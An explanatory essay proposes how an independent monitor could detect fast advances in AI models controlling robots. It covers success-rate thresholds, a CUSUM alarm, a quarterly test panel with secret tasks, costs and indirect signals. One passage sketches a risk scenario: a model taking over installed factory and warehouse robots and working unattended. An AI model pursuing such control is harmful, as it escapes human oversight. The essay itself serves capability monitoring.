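Robots could improve quickly in several ways, and no single test would detect all of them. The table gives a possible threshold for each. The numbers are judgement calls, but fixing them early stops anyone from adjusting them later. Odds here are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a rise in the success rate from 90% to 97% multiplies the odds by about the same factor as a rise from 20% to 50%.

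| Quantity | Change within six months | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success on fixed tasks | Odds of success rise fourfold | From 20% to 50% |
| Demonstrations needed for 80% success at a new task | Tenfold fall | From 100 to 10 |
| Transfer to a new body | Success on an untrained body reaches half the rate on a familiar one | 30% against 60% |
| Cost per completed task, including human help | Tenfold fall, or a fall below what a person costs | From $100 to $10 |

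Progress in autumn 2026 came close to the first threshold or passed it, depending on the measure. On XDOF's 16 tasks, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released two and a half months apart. Playground instead measures the best system's odds of outscoring π₀, the leading policy of October 2024. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months.

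The cost per completed task matters most for growth, because companies buy robots when they are cheaper than the alternative. Without human help, this cost is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. On RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots, the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Playground calculates that a success rate of nine in ten would reduce the cost per completed task to about $12. Fewer failures can't bring that cost below the cost of one attempt, so a larger effect on growth would also require cheaper attempts. The number of demonstrations a robot needs also matters for growth, because it determines much of the cost of starting a new job.

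Cost matters less for the more serious risks, since a ruler who wants machines to replace disloyal technicians might pay $1,000 for a repair. The ability to control unfamiliar robots matters more, because a model with that ability could use machines already installed in factories and warehouses. The model would also have to work for long periods without help, so a monitor concerned with these risks should include some long maintenance tasks and record every human intervention.

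### An alarm for a change in success rate

Suppose a laboratory runs the same tasks every day, and robots have been completing 20% of them. It wants to know as soon as possible if the rate rises to 40%. Testing after every trial whether the overall average has risen works badly, because months of old results dilute the new ones. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, gives more weight to recent results by keeping a running score:

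Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ).

Sₜ is the score after trial t, and it starts at zero. Each trial adds a weight wₜ, which is ln(p₁/p₀) after a success and ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] after a failure, where p₀ is the old success rate and p₁ is the rate the alarm should detect. If p₀ is 20% and p₁ is 40%, a success is twice as likely at the new rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. A failure is three quarters as likely, so it subtracts 0.288. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of failures before the change doesn't delay the alarm.

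While the true rate stays at 20%, the score tends to fall and is usually near zero. If the rate rises to 40%, the score gains an average of 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288, or about 0.104 per trial. An alarm set at a score of 7 would then go off after about 67 trials on average.

A score of 7 means that the results since the score last left zero are e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely at a 40% success rate as at 20%. With an alarm threshold of 7, false alarms are guaranteed to be at least about 1,100 trials apart on average, and the usual approximation gives more than 10,000. Raising the threshold to 10 raises the minimum to about 22,000 trials and delays a real alarm by only about 29 trials.

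The guarantee depends on knowing the old success rate. If the laboratory thinks the rate is 20% but it is really 25%, false alarms come about every 1,000 trials instead of every 10,000 or more. The order of the tasks also matters. If robots complete 80% of attempts at an easy task and the laboratory runs that task first, the alarm will go off after about 14 trials even though nothing has changed. The laboratory can avoid this by mixing the tasks in random order or giving each task its own weights.

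Weighting successes and failures separately is especially useful for tasks that robots almost never complete. If the old success rate is 1% and the alarm is tuned to detect a rise to 20%, each success adds 3.0 to the running total and each failure subtracts about 0.2. Three successes in ten trials are enough to trigger the alarm. XDOF's T-shirt task, which no model had completed before GPT-6.2 Astra, was a natural candidate for such an alarm.

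An alarm tuned to a doubling of the success rate is slow to detect smaller increases. If the rate rises only from 20% to 30%, the score climbs very slowly, and the alarm takes roughly 240 trials to go off.

### From a release to a published result

The CUSUM method assumes a steady stream of trials in which the success rate changes at an unknown time. A language model's ability usually changes on a known date, when its developer releases a new version, so retesting the same version every day reveals little. After a release, the laboratory needs to compare the new model with the old one, which takes 82 trials of each to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 40% one with the usual 80% power.

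The running score is still useful for detecting unannounced changes, such as a company updating a hosted model or somebody improving the software that connects the model to a robot. The score also suits the record of interventions from a working fleet, because those data arrive continuously.

Access can take longer than testing, depending mostly on the laboratory's preparations. XDOF's six stations can run 480 trials in a day. At that rate, an alarm would come after little more than an hour on average, and both halves of the comparison would take less than three hours. Connecting a new policy to a robot, checking the cameras and negotiating access can take days or weeks.

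| Model and release date | Result | Delay after release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | News report of Robocurve's robot tests | 3 days |
| | RoboColosseum's testing begins | 14 days |
| | RoboColosseum's results appear | About two months or more |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | News report of XDOF's test | 4 days |
| | Playground's updated index | 6 days |
| | Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid test | 8 days |

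The three-day report, Blanco's *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (2026), gives a cost per run of $0.94 for GPT-6 Astra and $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1, and notes that both failed at precise tasks. It wrongly describes Robocurve as part of OpenAI. According to Williams, an OpenAI employee's painting video brought wider attention the following week, so a demonstration drew more notice than the existing measurements.

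These short delays apply to models that anyone can use over the internet. Many companies that build both the robot and its policy give outsiders no access, and for them the delay has no upper limit. Developers can also use a model internally for months before releasing it. A monitor can shorten that part of the delay only by agreeing with developers to test models before release.

Tests that need no robot, such as coding benchmarks, would be a cheaper way to track robotic skill, but they can badly underestimate a large advance. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and ratings for robot control. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra, which made the largest jump so far, was rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, making its odds of outscoring another system about nine times the predicted odds. The gap remained after Playground also allowed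 for general intelligence scores. Playground suspects that developers have begun training models specifically to use robots, though its data can't confirm this.

### A workable panel

A monitor could run a large round of tests every quarter to keep results comparable over the years. It could also run quick tests after important releases, rather than wait up to three months for the next round.

The quarterly rounds could use three robot bodies (a Franka arm, a pair of YAM arms and a G1 humanoid), with eight anchor tasks for each. Six systems would attempt every task 25 times. Four would be new, including at least two frontier language models, and two would be older ones kept for reference. At least one reference system needs openly available weights, because companies can withdraw hosted models. For each system, 25 trials on one task are enough to detect a jump in success rate from 20% to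 60%, and the 200 trials across all eight tasks on one body can detect a rise in the average success rate from 20% to about 33%, if the trials are independent.

Rerunning old models helps separate better models from better test conditions. Suppose a new model succeeds in 40% of trials, and last year's model succeeded in 20% when it was first tested. If last year's model now succeeds in 35% on the same tasks, most of the apparent progress came from changes in the interface, the robot or the room. The monitor should announce an advance only if the gap between the two models remains when a second site repeats the test.

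Half of the tasks would be public, so that other laboratories can repeat them, and half would be secret. Testing a hosted model reveals the secret tasks to the company running it, because the company receives the instruction and every camera image. The monitor therefore needs agreements that forbid companies from keeping this material, and should replace a few secret tasks each year after running the old and new ones side by side. If scores rise on the public tasks but not on the secret ones, developers have probably trained their models for the public tasks.

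The tasks should range from easy to currently impossible. XDOF already expects models to saturate its two-month-old results soon, according to 量子位, and the success rate on one task, picking up bread with tongs, rose from 10% to 90% between the two Astra models. The monitor can test an almost solved task less often and add a harder one before the first stops being informative.

Liao and colleagues note that general-purpose policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background texture. A technician with limited time for the set-up should therefore check the camera and starting positions first.

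Two smaller tests would complete the panel. In the first, the laboratory would give the new model and a reference model 80 trials each on one robot body after every major release, about 12 times a year. In the second, it would introduce two new tasks per quarter and train two policies on 10, 30 and 100 demonstrations to see whether robots are learning from fewer examples.

| Part of the panel | Calculation | Trials a year |
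|---|---|---|
| Quarterly rounds | 3 bodies × 8 tasks × 6 systems × 25 trials × 4 rounds | 14,400 |
| Quick tests after releases | 12 releases × 2 models × 80 trials | 1,920 |
| Learning from demonstrations | 2 tasks × 3 amounts × 2 policies × 25 trials × 4 rounds | 1,200 |
| Total | | 17,520 |

Two existing operations suggest that the panel would need between one and five full-time operators. XDOF's figure works out at 80 trials a day for each station, so the panel would need about 220 station-days, or roughly one person's working year if each station has its own operator. RoboColosseum ran about 13,900 trials in 41 days with up to 30 operators, or at least 16 trials per operator per working day. This is far fewer than the length of a trial would suggest, because the operators worked at many real sites and also had to prepare new tasks and record demonstrations. At that pace, the panel would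 need five operators. A fixed laboratory with a humanoid that often needs attention could sensibly plan for three operators, two or three engineers and a statistician.

Model fees would be a smaller expense. If half of the systems in the quarterly rounds are language models, they would account for about 9,100 trials a year. Those trials would cost about $46,000 at the $5 per trial that Toropov reports, under $9,000 at Blanco's figure for GPT-6 Astra, and about $105,000 at the $11.50 per trial implied by Playground's hardest tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 10.1 seconds per prediction, down from 15 for its predecessor, so one operator can reset one station while the model runs at another. The laboratory should record the time and fees for every trial.

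Simulation can reduce the number of candidates for physical testing. Each new system requires 600 physical trials in a quarterly round, so choosing four out of 12 avoids 4,800 trials. NVIDIA lists at least 21 policies on its RoboLab leaderboard and reports that their order correlates strongly with RoboArena's ratings from real robots. The simulated ranking is good enough to set aside policies that perform very poorly, but too uncertain to choose between close competitors. The monitor should also run physical trials on a few randomly chosen rejects each year to find out how often the simulator is wrong. It should exempt leading language models from the screening, because missing a jump in one of them would be worse than running the extra trials.

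### Signals for systems that outsiders cannot test

A monitor could keep a dated record of robots that never come to a test laboratory, covering the same questions as Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks. It could also ask to visit a company, bringing a sealed box of objects and a list of tasks that the company has not seen. Running 80 trials in one day would be enough to roughly check a claim of high reliability, though the company could still choose which robot the visitors see.

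Other signals are indirect, and each can rise for reasons unrelated to skill.

| Signal | What can cause a false alarm | A better version of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Accident and intervention reports | More robots, easier work, or a change in what counts | Rate per working hour for a fixed kind of task |
| Purchases of robot data | Repetitive data, or data that a company never uses | Number of different sites and tasks |
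| Hiring | New funding, sales and factory jobs, or staff moving between teams | Jobs in testing, deployment and remote operation, counted separately |
| Orders for gears, motors and sensors | Stockpiling, or demand from other industries | Orders matched to robots that customers are using |

Intervention reports come closest to measuring skill, but only if they include the hours worked. If a fleet's interventions double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month while its working hours rise fourfold, the robots need half as many interventions per hour. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the robots were getting worse.

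MolmoAct2 shows why data purchases can mislead a monitor. Ai2, the research institute that built it, says the model's two-armed dataset alone contains more than 30 times the robot data used for the first MolmoAct. The new model improved on the first by using two arms without fine-tuning for each task. Yet it succeeded in no more than 13% of its attempts in any category of RoboColosseum's Open Track, so a monitor relying on the data would have inferred a much larger change than the trials showed.

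Hiring data can mislead a monitor because a company's robotics staff can shrink while its models get better at robotics. For example, Shao reported that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers to other teams in November as its general-purpose models began to control robots.

Component orders give the earliest warning but are the least closely tied to progress in software. A tenfold rise in orders for precision gears might come from a company with a working household robot, or from one that raised money by showing investors a video.

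Combining signals helps less when they share a cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rapid advance happens in one quarter out of ten, and that each signal triggers an alarm in 70% of quarters with an advance and 20% of those without. After one alarm, the chance of a real advance is 28%. After three independent alarms, it would be 83%. But an investment boom would raise data purchases, hiring and component orders at once, so three alarms together may be little better than one. The alarms are most useful for deciding which company to ask for a test.

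### Who is building this capacity

Several organisations already run parts of such a panel, and most of the work is less than a year old. XDOF runs fast, repeatable tests on real robot arms, and its staff mark each step, missed grasp and collision by hand. Playground combines results from many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has tested models on arms in its own laboratory and in simulation, and publishes time and cost alongside its scores.

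Robocurve, a two-person company founded in San Francisco in 2026, wants to provide continuous independent testing. Its Y Combinator launch page, *Robocurve*, compares the plan with what METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do for language models. Robocurve is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It plans tests for real jobs across several industries, starting with those likely to have the largest effect on employment and forecasts of AI progress.

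Robocurve's first product, Inspect Robots, is free software for running and recording robot tests. It works with about 40 vision-language-action models and more than 260 language models, keeps a full log of each trial, and can repeat a test in a simulated copy of the scene. Once a laboratory has connected its robot, it can switch to another supported model without writing a new interface, which could shorten set-up considerably. The software doesn't provide robots, people to reset them or access to private models. In an early trial, Robocurve found that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with a pair of YAM arms and sometimes did better than MolmoAct2.

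Robocurve also invites companies to submit their models and robots for evaluation. As a small start-up, it could come to depend on them for access or income, which would make it harder to publish results they dislike. Agreeing in advance to publish every result would reduce this problem.

RoboColosseum has the most physical capacity, with more than 100 robots in five countries. Nguyen and colleagues promise 10,000 free hours of evaluation to academic laboratories and partners. If these are operators' hours and work proceeds at the first study's pace, 10,000 hours would cover about 20,000 trials, slightly more than the panel needs in a year. The network can also respond quickly. One of its leaders reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached first place on the SO-101 arm within a day.

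The partners plan to publish every trial, including the failures. O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, argues that developers need these records because training data rarely include examples of robots recovering from a slip or a dropped object. Outsiders could also use them to check the scoring. But publishing failures on a secret task would reveal the task, so a monitor should withhold those recordings until it retires the task.

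Public bodies have so far contributed mainly money and tools. Singapore's National Robotics Programme funds RoboColosseum through a grant for collecting robot data and evaluating robots. The British government's AI Security Institute developed Inspect Evals, a collection of software tests for AI models. One of Robocurve's founders, formerly of the institute, contributed heavily to Inspect Evals, which influenced the design of Inspect Robots.

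A government could get most of the proposed panel by paying existing laboratories to rerun fixed tasks and running the secret tasks itself. It could also require companies to report interventions alongside hours worked and to provide models before release, which private testers can't do. Those two powers would do the most to extend monitoring to robots that outsiders can't now test.
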